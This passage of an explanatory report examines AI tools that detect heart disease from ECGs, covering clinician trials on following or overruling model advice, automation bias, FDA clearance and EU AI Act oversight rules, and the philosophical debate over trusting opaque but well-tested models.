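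EchoNext is becoming available outside the hospitals that developed it. On 29 October 2026, the technology company egnite (2026) announced a pilot with Pathway Labs and Stamford Health to identify and manage patients with structural heart disease. Doctors can also use EchoNext for free through OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot, by submitting a patient's ECG. Unlike the automatic screening in SAGE, this relies on a doctor choosing to submit the ECG, and a doctor who does so usually suspects a heart problem already. The doctors in Queens had settled on asthma, so they would have had little reason to submit one.

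Other models cost money to use. *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG* (Hodson, 2026) reports that Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, pays hospitals about $136 for each outpatient ECG that such software analyses. At that price and one extra diagnosis per 204 people screened, the software alone would cost about $28,000 per extra diagnosis. Whether that is good value depends on how much longer or better those patients live, which the low-EF trials did not establish.

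## Tests of clinicians given advice they cannot check

A trial measures the combined effect of a model, its alerts and the doctors who receive them. To study the doctors alone, researchers give doctors cases with known answers and compare their performance with and without the model's advice. Doctors can err by following the model when it is wrong or dismissing it when it is right. Most of these experiments use findings that a doctor could in principle see, such as a tumour on a mammogram, so their results apply only partly to signals that nobody can see. A test of EchoNext comes closest to studying doctors who cannot check the advice.

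### Cardiologists reading ECGs with EchoNext

The developers of EchoNext asked 13 cardiologists to judge from ECGs whether patients had structural heart disease. The cardiologists made 3,200 readings of a much smaller set of ECGs, half of them with the model's output and half without, as NewYork-Presbyterian describes. In the table, the accuracy of the cardiologists alone comes from JUCM's *AI Model Expands ECG’s Diagnostic Potential* and the other figures from AJMC:

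| | Cardiologists alone | Cardiologists with EchoNext's output | EchoNext alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.0% | 69.2% | 77.3% |
| Sensitivity | | 64.7% | 72.6% |
| Specificity | | 72.4% | 80.7% |

These rates imply that about 42% of the readings were for patients with disease. Answering "no disease" every time would have given about 58% accuracy, so the cardiologists' 64% suggests they could see only a little of the signal. Pierre Elias, who led the work, says doctors learn in medical school that an ECG cannot reveal structural heart disease.

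The model's output raised the cardiologists' accuracy by 5 points, but they would have gained 13 by copying its answers. Each reading ended in a yes or a no, so whenever a cardiologist disagreed with the model, exactly one of them was right. The cardiologists finished 8.1 points below the model, so in every 100 readings they rejected about eight more of its correct answers than its wrong ones.

If the cardiologists had overruled the model in 20 of every 100 readings, about 6 of those decisions would have been right and 14 wrong. The true number of disagreements may have been higher or lower, but more of the overrides must have been wrong than right. Even if the cardiologists had corrected all the model's errors, they would also have changed about 31 correct answers per 100 readings to wrong ones, and only 42% of their overrides would have been right.

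By overriding the model, the assisted cardiologists missed about 8 more of every 100 patients with disease than the model did, and raised about 8 more false alarms per 100 patients without disease. Neither caution nor scepticism about alarms would by itself explain both kinds of error.

The cardiologists had only the ECGs. JUCM points out that they lacked the history and physical examination a doctor would normally have. The experiment therefore shows how well doctors overrule the model when they have only the ECG, and cardiologists in a clinic might do better.

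### When overruling the model helps

Suppose that a model flags 100 patients and 30 of them have a weak heart, which is about the positive predictive value in the four-site study of the Mayo model. One doctor dismisses 20 of the warnings because those ECGs look normal. If a normal appearance adds no information beyond what the model has already used, about 6 of those 20 patients have weak hearts, the same as if the doctor had picked them at random. Another doctor dismisses 20 warnings because those patients had normal ultrasound scans last month. Perhaps one of them has a weak heart, so this doctor avoids as many follow-up scans as the first but misses far fewer cases.

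The difference is whether the doctor's information says anything about the disease once the warning is taken into account. In terms of odds:

Odds after the new information = odds after the warning × P(information | disease and warning) / P(information | no disease and warning)

If the information is equally common in flagged patients with and without the disease, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. Suppose a flagged patient has a 30% probability of disease and an ECG that looks normal to the doctor. If the model's score, which was based on the same ECG, already reflects everything the doctor can see, the probability is still 30%. A doctor who halves the odds because the ECG looks normal would get about 18%, having counted the ECG twice.

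Radiologists seem to make this mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own. The signs were at least partly visible to them, since the predictions concerned conditions that radiologists diagnose from X-rays, such as pneumonia.

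Clinicians who cannot see the signal may still find a reason to distrust the model's output by looking at the recording. A cardiologist may notice that an electrode was loose, and an ophthalmologist may notice that a photograph misses the optic disc. More often, useful information will come from outside the recording, such as symptoms, earlier scans or a blood test. Such information can also justify overruling a negative result, for example by scanning a breathless patient whom the model has cleared.

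Even when a doctor knows a patient well, that knowledge may not show whether an alert is correct. One of the primary care clinicians whom Barry and colleagues interviewed after EAGLE received an alert about a patient with end-stage liver failure. The clinician "knew immediately" that the alert would not be valid, then wondered whether it might be correct. Liver failure does not show that the heart pumps normally, so the alert could still have been correct. Liver failure may be a good reason not to order a scan, though, because finding a weak heart might not change the patient's care. Likewise, some of the alerts that clinicians dismissed in EAGLE were probably right about the heart but still sensible to dismiss.

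### Following wrong advice

Experiments with visible findings show that doctors readily accept errors they could have caught. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Doctors would probably stop trusting a product that was wrong that often, so these rates are not suitable as estimates for a clinic.

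A 2023 study in *JAMA* tested whether clinicians notice when a model is biased. Researchers at the University of Michigan gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, so the participants could see the relevant signs. They had to decide whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease.

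The researchers built some of the models to be systematically wrong. One rated anyone aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half the participants also saw a saliency map, which for a biased model highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

The Hospitalist reports that participants were right 73% of the time without AI. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when they also saw maps of the areas it relied on. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with the maps. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, had expected participants to notice that the biased models relied on the wrong areas, because the researchers had made the maps obvious.

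Explanations have added little elsewhere too. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans, where abnormalities are generally visible. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that could be due to chance.

If doctors follow wrong predictions, one remedy is to hide the predictions most likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 clinicians with similar cases, again with the X-ray, history, examination and laboratory results available. One group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, a message saying that the model "defers to you" replaced every wrong prediction and a few correct ones.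 These are the results for the conditions on which the model was wrong or deferred:

| | No AI | Shown the prediction | Told that the model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without having the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left untreated despite having it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Clinicians seem to have taken the absence of a prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test this difference properly. The researchers could hide every error only because they knew the diagnoses, so a real system would still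 show clinicians some wrong predictions.

Deferring to the clinician also assumes that the clinician can make the judgment without the model. The Michigan participants could go back to the X-ray and the laboratory results. But if an ECG model gives no prediction about whether a heart is weak, the doctor will learn little from looking at the trace again, and the sensible response is to rely on symptoms or order a scan.

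Measuring how often people follow an AI's errors requires reliable labels. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people appeared to follow the AI's errors in 15.6% of readings when the researchers used the dataset's original labels. The rate was 7.8% when the researchers used independent radiologists' answers and kept only the 27 of 50 images that were unambiguous. Part of the drop came from removing the difficult images, but some apparent errors were cases where the AI and the person were both right and the label was wrong. In every remaining error, the AI had missed disease and the person had accepted its answer. Radiologists could determine the correct labels in this study by looking at the images.

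### Dismissing correct advice

Doctors also reject good advice when they can see the evidence for it. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) asked five cardiologists to read 200 heart ultrasound scans, half from patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve. The AI used only the measurements from each scan, and the cardiologists could see both those measurements and the images.

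The AI flagged all 100 severe cases. The five cardiologists identified 79.4% of them without its help and 83.8% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with its help, they dismissed about one in six of its correct warnings, and none of them consistently accepted its advice. Most of their errors involved severely narrowed valves that lacked one of the usual signs, a high pressure difference across the valve.

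The AI also flagged 18 of 50 moderately narrowed valves, so the cardiologists had some reason to doubt its warnings. Its perfect score on severe cases is partly due to the study's design, because its makers built guideline criteria into it and the study defined severe disease by similar measurements. Some of the authors work with Echo IQ, which makes the software. Still, the cardiologists could have checked each warning against numbers on the screen, whereas an ECG model would have given them no such numbers to check.

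Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both failures in the same people. They asked 46 dermatology doctors written questions, then showed them an AI's answer with passages from the sources it cited. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors who had been wrong adopted a correct AI answer 64.3% of the time, and doctors who had been right kept their answer against a wrong one 64.6% of the time. Both rates depended heavily on whether the doctor thought that a cited passage supported the AI:

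| | At least one passage seemed to support the AI | None did |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong doctor adopted the AI's correct answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Right doctor resisted the AI's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Reading this evidence made the doctors more willing to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Without evidence they found convincing, they resisted nearly all the wrong answers but also rejected most of the correct ones. An ECG warning comes with no passage to read, so doctors might similarly dismiss too many warnings. The comparison is loose, because a doctor who has read a passage and found it unhelpful has more reason for doubt than one who was given no passage.

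Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites contrary evidence that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to check. Both tendencies may occur in different settings. For example, a rushed junior doctor might accept advice that an experienced specialist would reject. In the EchoNext study, the cardiologists' main problem was rejecting too much of the advice, but they were specialists working without patients, and one such study cannot settle which failure is more common with signals doctors cannot see.

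### Whether clinicians and patients accept such findings

For *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom (2026) interviewed 12 doctors in Stockholm who read ECGs daily or almost daily. The interviews covered models that might find patterns no person can see. One doctor compared opaque algorithms to "oracles" and worried about how to talk to patients about them. Another thought full transparency might be unnecessary, since doctors already rely on laboratory tests such as troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. A third would accept a number alone for some blood tests but wanted "more solid evidence" before believing an AI that suggested atrial fibrillation.

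Several of the 12 clinicians said they would trust the model only if it had been validated, and one also wanted clear guidance on when doctors may rely on its reading. None of them had used such a model in practice, so these views are expectations. The American clinicians Barry and colleagues interviewed had used one, and they were also divided. One was glad to get an alert about a diagnosis they would have missed. Another would not act on an alert without examining the patient and listening to the heart.

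*Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* describes German focus groups in which patients were also divided over using a "black box" in radiology. Some participants did not mind one if it had proved superior, while a roughly equal number did mind. Participants said they could not judge the quality of an AI diagnosis themselves and wanted developers to disclose its accuracy and the kind of data used in training.

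*Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance* surveyed 130 patients about AI in prostate cancer diagnosis, where a pathologist can see the findings under a microscope. If the AI had clinical approval, 44% would be comfortable with it without further information, while 51% wanted to know more. Patients generally cared more about how researchers had tested the AI and how it compared with a pathologist than about how developers had built it. Knowing who had ultimate responsibility for the diagnosis was the factor most often rated important, by 105 of the 128 patients who answered.

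## What regulators require of software whose findings cannot be seen

Several of the Stockholm doctors would trust an opaque model only if somebody had validated it. Regulators decide what evidence a company must produce before it can sell one. The FDA asks for evidence of accuracy and limits the uses the company may claim for the result, but it does not require that a doctor be able to see the signal. EU law will require developers to make human oversight possible, but that duty does not yet apply to medical devices and may change again before it does.

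### The US test of independent review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some software that advises health professionals out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
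3. It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its advice independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

This guidance, dated 29 January 2026, replaced a 6 January version, which had replaced the 2022 guidance, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It is the agency's interpretation of the law and is not binding.

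Software that reads ECGs, X-rays or eye photographs for a medical purpose fails the first condition, so it is a device whether or not a doctor can review its reasoning. The FDA names the ECG waveform and the QRS complex as examples of patterns. It does not regulate software that analyses the retina to control entry to a building, because that purpose is not medical.

How the FDA treats software can depend more on the kind of input than on the prediction. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Software that estimated the same risk from an eye photograph would be a device.

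The fourth condition could matter if a model found a hidden signal in ordinary records. Researchers have already inferred race from vital signs, and the FDA generally does not count vital signs taken at separate visits as a pattern. A company selling such a model would have to enable independent review. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation results, along with relevant facts about the patient, such as missing values. A doctor could learn from this how well the software works but not why it flagged a particular patient, and so would probably still have to rely primarily on the software.

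Software that fails the test can still be sold, but the company must follow the rules for devices. For the two ECG products below, that meant obtaining FDA clearance.

### The evidence behind two clearances

For this type of clearance, known as 510(k), a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Anumana's low-EF software, cleared in September 2023, and EchoNext, cleared on 8 June 2026, both used Viz HCM for comparison. Because Viz HCM analyses ECGs for signs of a different disease, in which the heart muscle becomes abnormally thick, the companies also had to test their own products against ultrasound scans. The table combines the clearance records for FDA applications K232699 (Anumana) and K260332 (EchoNext).

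| | Anumana's low-EF software | EchoNext |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Help screen for an EF of 40% or less in adults at risk of heart failure | Identify adults who may need follow-up for structural heart disease |
| Reference standard | Ultrasound scan within 30 days of the ECG | Ultrasound scan within 30 days of the ECG |
| Validation sample | 16,000 patients at four US health systems, 13,960 with usable ECGs | 102,219 patients at four US and Canadian health systems |
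| Patients with the condition | 7.9% | 34.8% |
| Sensitivity | 84.5% | 73.7% |
| Specificity | 83.6% | 75.2% |
| PPV | 30.5% | 61.6% |
| Cleared patients who had the condition | 1.6% | 15.4% |

EchoNext has the higher PPV only because more than a third of its validation patients had structural heart disease. If 10% had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 25%. The company makes this adjustment for two of the six specific conditions EchoNext can report. For a leaking valve, it estimates that the PPV would fall from 42.2% to 16.0% if the share of patients with the condition were 5% instead of 16.4%.

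Anumana had to reach 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. EchoNext also met all its targets, but its public summary does not give them. Its sensitivity was 80.1% for a low EF, 54.9% for a narrowed aortic valve and 48.2% for a severely thickened left ventricle. The target for a thickened ventricle therefore cannot have been higher than 48.2%, and EchoNext was cleared for this finding although it missed more than half of the cases.

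The EchoNext summary describes the same validation as both "retrospective" and "prospectively enrolled". Either way, the validation included only patients whose doctors had ordered both tests, a weakness it shares with the other accuracy studies.

The clinical evidence in both summaries covers the software's accuracy, not whether doctors make better decisions with its output. EchoNext's makers tested the product with 15 representative users, who made no errors in operating it, but this result doesn't show that users can tell when its answer is wrong.

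### Uses that the labels rule out

Both labels limit how far a doctor should rely on the result. Under Anumana's label, doctors should not treat the result as a stand-alone diagnosis, use the software to monitor patients (for example, to track whether a weak heart is recovering), or use it on ECGs from patients whose heartbeat a pacemaker controls. Under EchoNext's label, doctors should not use the software on any patient with a pacemaker, use it in place of a full evaluation, or rely on it to make or confirm a diagnosis.

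Under its label, EchoNext can only identify patients for follow-up, and the diagnosis has to come from another test. NewYork-Presbyterian nevertheless quotes a claim that doctors can now "diagnose critical, high-risk conditions that the human eye can't".

Neither label requires the confirmatory scan. Anumana's leaves the decision to the doctor. About half the flagged patients in EAGLE's alert group had no scan, and a doctor who did not order one when using the commercial product would not violate its label.

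EchoNext's label, like Anumana's, warns against false reassurance by saying that its results are not intended to rule out follow-up. These warnings may be hard to follow. In the Michigan experiment on withheld predictions, clinicians seemed to treat a missing prediction as a negative one. A message that the software did not detect a low EF could more easily lead to the same mistake.

### Article 14 and the duty to enable oversight

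EU law deals with the overseer more directly. Under the AI Act's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Medical software is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it generally does for software that informs diagnosis. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the developer must enable the overseer to:

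- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely.

Correctly interpreting a warning based on an invisible signal could mean understanding the output or explaining why the software produced it. A doctor who reads "low EF detected" and knows that about 30% of flagged patients in a similar population had a low EF has understood the output, but no doctor could explain why the software flagged a particular ECG. The first meaning fits the article better, because the duty concerns the output rather than the reasons behind it. But understanding the output would not reveal some problems, such as the influence of race on a warning.

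Developers can easily let doctors override the software, since both ECG products only notify the doctor, who can ignore them. The article does not require the doctor to have good grounds for an override. But oversight must be effective, and the cardiologists who read ECGs with EchoNext's output rejected its correct answers more often than its wrong ones. A developer could better serve the article's purpose by telling doctors which further test would justify an override.

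Noticing malfunctions is the duty an individual clinician is least able to meet. A doctor can spot an error message or a sudden jump in alerts, but one who sees only a few flagged patients a month cannot tell that the software has started to miss more weak hearts. The hospital would have to combine results from many patients to detect that.

Hospitals must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Springlex's copy of *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. They do not have to obtain a second opinion, because Article 14, as reproduced by DATUREX, requires two people to verify a result separately only when a system identifies someone biometrically. A second cardiologist would add little if neither doctor could see the signal.

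### When the EU duty applies

These duties were due to apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the new date covers AI in medical devices.

Systems already on the EU market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. A system qualifies if the company has lawfully sold one unit of the same type and model. Retinal products that reach the market before the deadline could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years, and their makers would have a reason to avoid major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, which may matter to companies that sell to public hospitals.

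The duty could also shrink before 2028. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where other product law already gives equal protection, and in those cases it can limit duties under the AI Act, including Article 14. A December 2025 proposal to revise the EU's medical device rules would go further, removing medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements unless the Commission reapplied some of them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*.

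In June 2026, the Council of the European Union reported in *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) that several member states supported limiting the Act's application to devices. The European Parliament was aiming to vote in early 2027. The trade association MedTech Europe failed to get parallel requirements removed in the July law and sees this revision as its next chance to avoid them. Campaigners opposed a similar change earlier in the year, arguing in Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the high-risk label but lose the meaningful obligations that go with it.

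### Monitoring after release

In the US, companies must report adverse events linked to their devices and correct faults. The clearance letters for the two ECG products do not set a schedule for retesting their accuracy. Incident reports are useful when software crashes or someone can connect an injury to it, but they are much less likely to reveal missed disease. If the software gives a patient a negative result and heart failure appears months later, the doctor may have no reason to suspect the software.

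Suppose that, in the invented example of screening 10,000 people, a change to the hospital's ECG machines reduced sensitivity from 86% to 60% and left specificity unchanged:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 1,544 | 1,492 |
| Flagged people with a low EF | 11% | 8% |
| Missed cases | 28 | 80 |

The small fall in the number of flags could easily be due to chance. If the hospital scanned everyone flagged, it might notice that fewer scans found a low EF, but it could conclude that fewer of its patients were ill. Only scans of people the software had cleared would show directly that missed cases had nearly tripled.

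The EU's rules come closer to requiring this kind of check. Article 72 of the amended AI Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires companies to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. But it does not specifically require anyone to scan a sample of cleared patients. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

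### Model updates and patient groups

EchoNext's model is locked, so it does not keep learning from new patients. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists no advance approval for updates to the model. A change that could significantly affect the software's safety or effectiveness would therefore need a new FDA review.

Anumana obtained such approval in July 2025. FDA clearance K250652 lets it release certain improved versions without a new application. The company must test each version on data from several centres, at least 20% of it new. At least one of sensitivity and specificity must improve, in either the estimate or the lower end of its confidence interval, and neither may fall. Anumana must also tell users about each update.

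This would catch an update that made the software less accurate overall, but could miss one that harmed a particular group, because the published criteria set no minimum for separate groups. Suppose that one in ten patients with a low EF belongs to that group. If an update raised sensitivity from 84.5% to 86% for everyone else but reduced it to 75% for the group, overall sensitivity would still rise, to 84.9%. The update would pass as long as specificity did not fall.

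Figures for each group would expose the problem, but the public records contain few of them. The EchoNext summary states that the software met its targets in every group by age, sex, race and ethnicity without giving the results. Anumana's summary reports no significant difference by race or sex, based on the diagnostic odds ratio. This ratio compares the odds of a positive result in people with and without the disease:

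Diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

A sensitivity of 85% with a specificity of 84% gives a ratio of about 30, and so does a sensitivity of 75% with a specificity of 91%. Two groups could therefore have equal ratios even if the software missed 15% of cases in one and 25% in the other. The four-site study found no noticeable gap by race or sex, so this is a weakness of the test rather than evidence of a fault in Anumana's product.

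Article 13 of the AI Act requires the instructions for high-risk systems to give their performance for specific groups where appropriate. Calculating performance by group may require data on race or ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. The July law allows both developers and hospitals to use such data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends. A hospital might then have to collect the data again to check the next version of the software.

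## Arguments over what oversight requires when no one can see the signal

Hospitals usually rely on a clinician to review the output of medical AI, known as having a "human in the loop". *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) notes that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this, but calls it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software. In its example, a doctor judges a thyroid nodule harmless on ultrasound, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. The doctor can look at the nodule again, whereas when an AI tool warns of a weak heart from an ECG that looks normal, the doctor has no visible sign to re-examine. Some critics conclude that a clinician's review is no safeguard in such cases.

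### The sceptical argument

The critics' reasoning can be set out in three steps:

1. A clinician oversees an AI finding only if the clinician can tell when it is wrong.
2. When a finding rests on an imperceptible signal, the clinician cannot tell when it is wrong.
3. Therefore, a clinician who reviews such findings does not oversee them.

Gichoya and colleagues come close to this argument. They write that human oversight is "of limited use" against a model's hidden use of race, because experts cannot identify race from medical images. If a model made more errors in one racial group, radiologists "would not be able to tell". Abulibdeh (2026) goes further in *Who's really in the loop?* and describes human-in-the-loop oversight in health care as more "symbolic reassurance" than protection.

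The conclusion follows only if "tell" means the same thing in both premises. If it means telling by looking at the image or trace, the second premise is true by definition, but the first is false, because a doctor can discover a false alarm by sending the flagged patient for an ultrasound scan, without seeing anything unusual in the ECG. If it means finding out in any way, the first premise is plausible, but the second is false whenever a good second test exists. The argument therefore works only for findings that have no such test.

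Comparing a model's error rates across racial groups works well when the hidden signal is race. Radiologists cannot see whether a model has used race, and Gichoya and colleagues point out that they typically do not know the patient's race either. Telling them would not solve the problem, because in a single patient an error caused by race looks like any other error. Suppose a model misses fluid around the lung in 20% of the White patients who have it and 28% of the Black patients who do. No radiologist could notice that gap from memory. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level would require about 440 patients with fluid from each group, all with confirmed diagnoses.

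Gichoya and colleagues recommend auditing performance by race, sex and age, which would shift oversight from the person reading the image to someone comparing many results. They acknowledge that their study established no new disparities in performance. They also say that models "appear to make use of" race to produce different outcomes, but their experiments did not test this. Emory University quotes Gichoya as hoping that, once researchers understand how models recognise race, they could use that ability to reduce bias.

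The first premise also sets a high standard if it requires clinicians to recognise every error. Someone who caught half the errors and rarely rejected correct answers would still be a useful overseer. The cardiologists who read ECGs with EchoNext's output did not meet even this lower standard, since they rejected more correct answers than wrong ones.

Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a 2026 proposal that clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. A doctor could have all four and still not know whether a flagged ECG came from a weak heart. *Beyond Automation* adds information and independence to a similar list. When the signal is imperceptible, the doctor lacks information, and can get it from an ultrasound scan but not from studying the ECG for longer.

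Some practical advice could make oversight worse. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, says staff should recognise unreliable or inappropriate outputs, such as an unexpected result from a diagnostic tool. But a low-EF model is most useful when its result is unexpected. A doctor who treated unexpected results as errors would dismiss the findings the hospital bought the software to provide.

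Making doctors think for themselves first does not seem to help either. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment in which some physicians had to make an independent assessment, a technique called cognitive forcing. This did not make their oversight more effective. The researchers want the technique tested on other tasks, including image classification, but it is unlikely to help if the physician cannot detect the finding at all.

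*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. These tasks cover only part of clinical practice, but the result suggests that adding a person can reduce accuracy even when the AI does not rely on a signal that people cannot see.

### Trusting a well-tested process

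Defenders of opaque models reply that medicine has never required an explanation for every treatment that works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons removed as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would keep cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. These defenders conclude that careful testing is a better reason to trust a model than a plausible account of how it works.

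Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give this view a philosophical basis that they call computational reliabilism. A person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that produces trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is software that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff do not have to follow the calculation if they have good evidence that the software is reliable. That evidence can take four forms:

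- verification and validation, which compare the software's answers with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is merely an artefact of the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts.

Durán (2025) extends the account to machine learning and looks for such evidence in how people specified, coded, used and maintained the algorithm.

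Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanation software can replace this evidence. Such software is usually a second program that describes the AI, and users have no more reason to trust it than the AI itself. This is a fair warning about saliency maps, but some explanations are still useful because researchers can turn them into measurements and test them on new patients, as they did with the slur in high-risk ECGs.

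Low-EF models have had a good deal of validation and some history of use. They have less support from expert judgement, which Durán and Jongsma consider the most important kind of evidence in medicine. Experts can assess how researchers chose the patients and measured EF, but they cannot reliably judge from an ECG whether the model is right about a particular heart.

Describing a device as "right most of the time" can also mislead. In the four-site study, the commercial low-EF device was right about approximately 84% of patients, but only 30.5% of those it flagged. Its reliability therefore justifies believing that a similar flagged patient has about a 30% chance of a low EF, not that the patient has one.

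### What reliability leaves open

A model's reliability depends on where and for what purpose people use it. Durán and Jongsma accept this, noting that the cancer software Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Philosophers call a related difficulty the generality problem. A warning about a 35-year-old woman can be described as coming from the low-EF device, from that device used on people under 40, or from that device used on ECGs from her hospital's machines. Each description has its own error rate. A narrower description fits her better, but its error rate is estimated from fewer patients, and no rule determines which description to use.

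The purpose a prediction is used for also matters. One neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was accurate under existing care, because hospitals typically sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could safely go home would have endangered patients with asthma.

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that good test results alone cannot establish that a deep network is reliable. Networks that score equally well in testing can behave very differently in use, and a test set may include too few of the unusual cases that occur in practice. With an ordinary scientific model, researchers can also examine how it works to find out where it is likely to fail. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep networks. Scorzato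 (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that the complexity of these networks makes their reliability hard to estimate. Testing at more hospitals reduces this uncertainty but cannot cover every future condition.

An alternative is to use models that people can understand. *The Allure of Simplicity* compares explanation software, reliabilism and models designed to be interpretable, and calls the last option the most promising. In the Stanford study of low EF, the five-measurement formula had an AUC of 0.86 and the neural network 0.94. If scores follow bell curves and both models raise false alarms in 16% of people without a low EF, the formula would detect about 70% of people with a low EF and the network about 89%. A doctor could check every number in the formula, but more patients would go undiagnosed. The gap might be smaller at other hospitals,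 where the simpler models lost less accuracy.

An algorithm's reliability can also change over time. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine an algorithm that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. It has learned that people who live near a toxic factory tend to have worse disease. The factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but five years later the algorithm is rating these patients' cancers as more serious than they are. Some of them may have unnecessary surgery, which is hard to recognise afterwards because nobody can observe what the tumour would have done if left alone.

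Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment. But a trial that ended before the factory closed would not reveal it, so trial results can also go out of date. Some changes can be detected without a trial, as when new ultrasound scans show that a low-EF model has become less accurate. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists more ordinary causes of change, including new devices, different coding systems, and shifts in the patient population or clinical practice. Locking a model prevents changes to its software but does not prevent these other changes.

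Even a reliable result does not determine what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma themselves distinguish between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it. If an algorithm finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, doctors who accept the prediction and want to be safe may still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

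Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, discuss a harder case, in which an imagined AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of stomach or bowel bleeding. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. The patient is stable and worried about bleeding, and medical guidelines give no definite answer. Pozzi and colleagues argue that none of three general policies (deferring to the AI, overruling it or asking another doctor) handles this case well.

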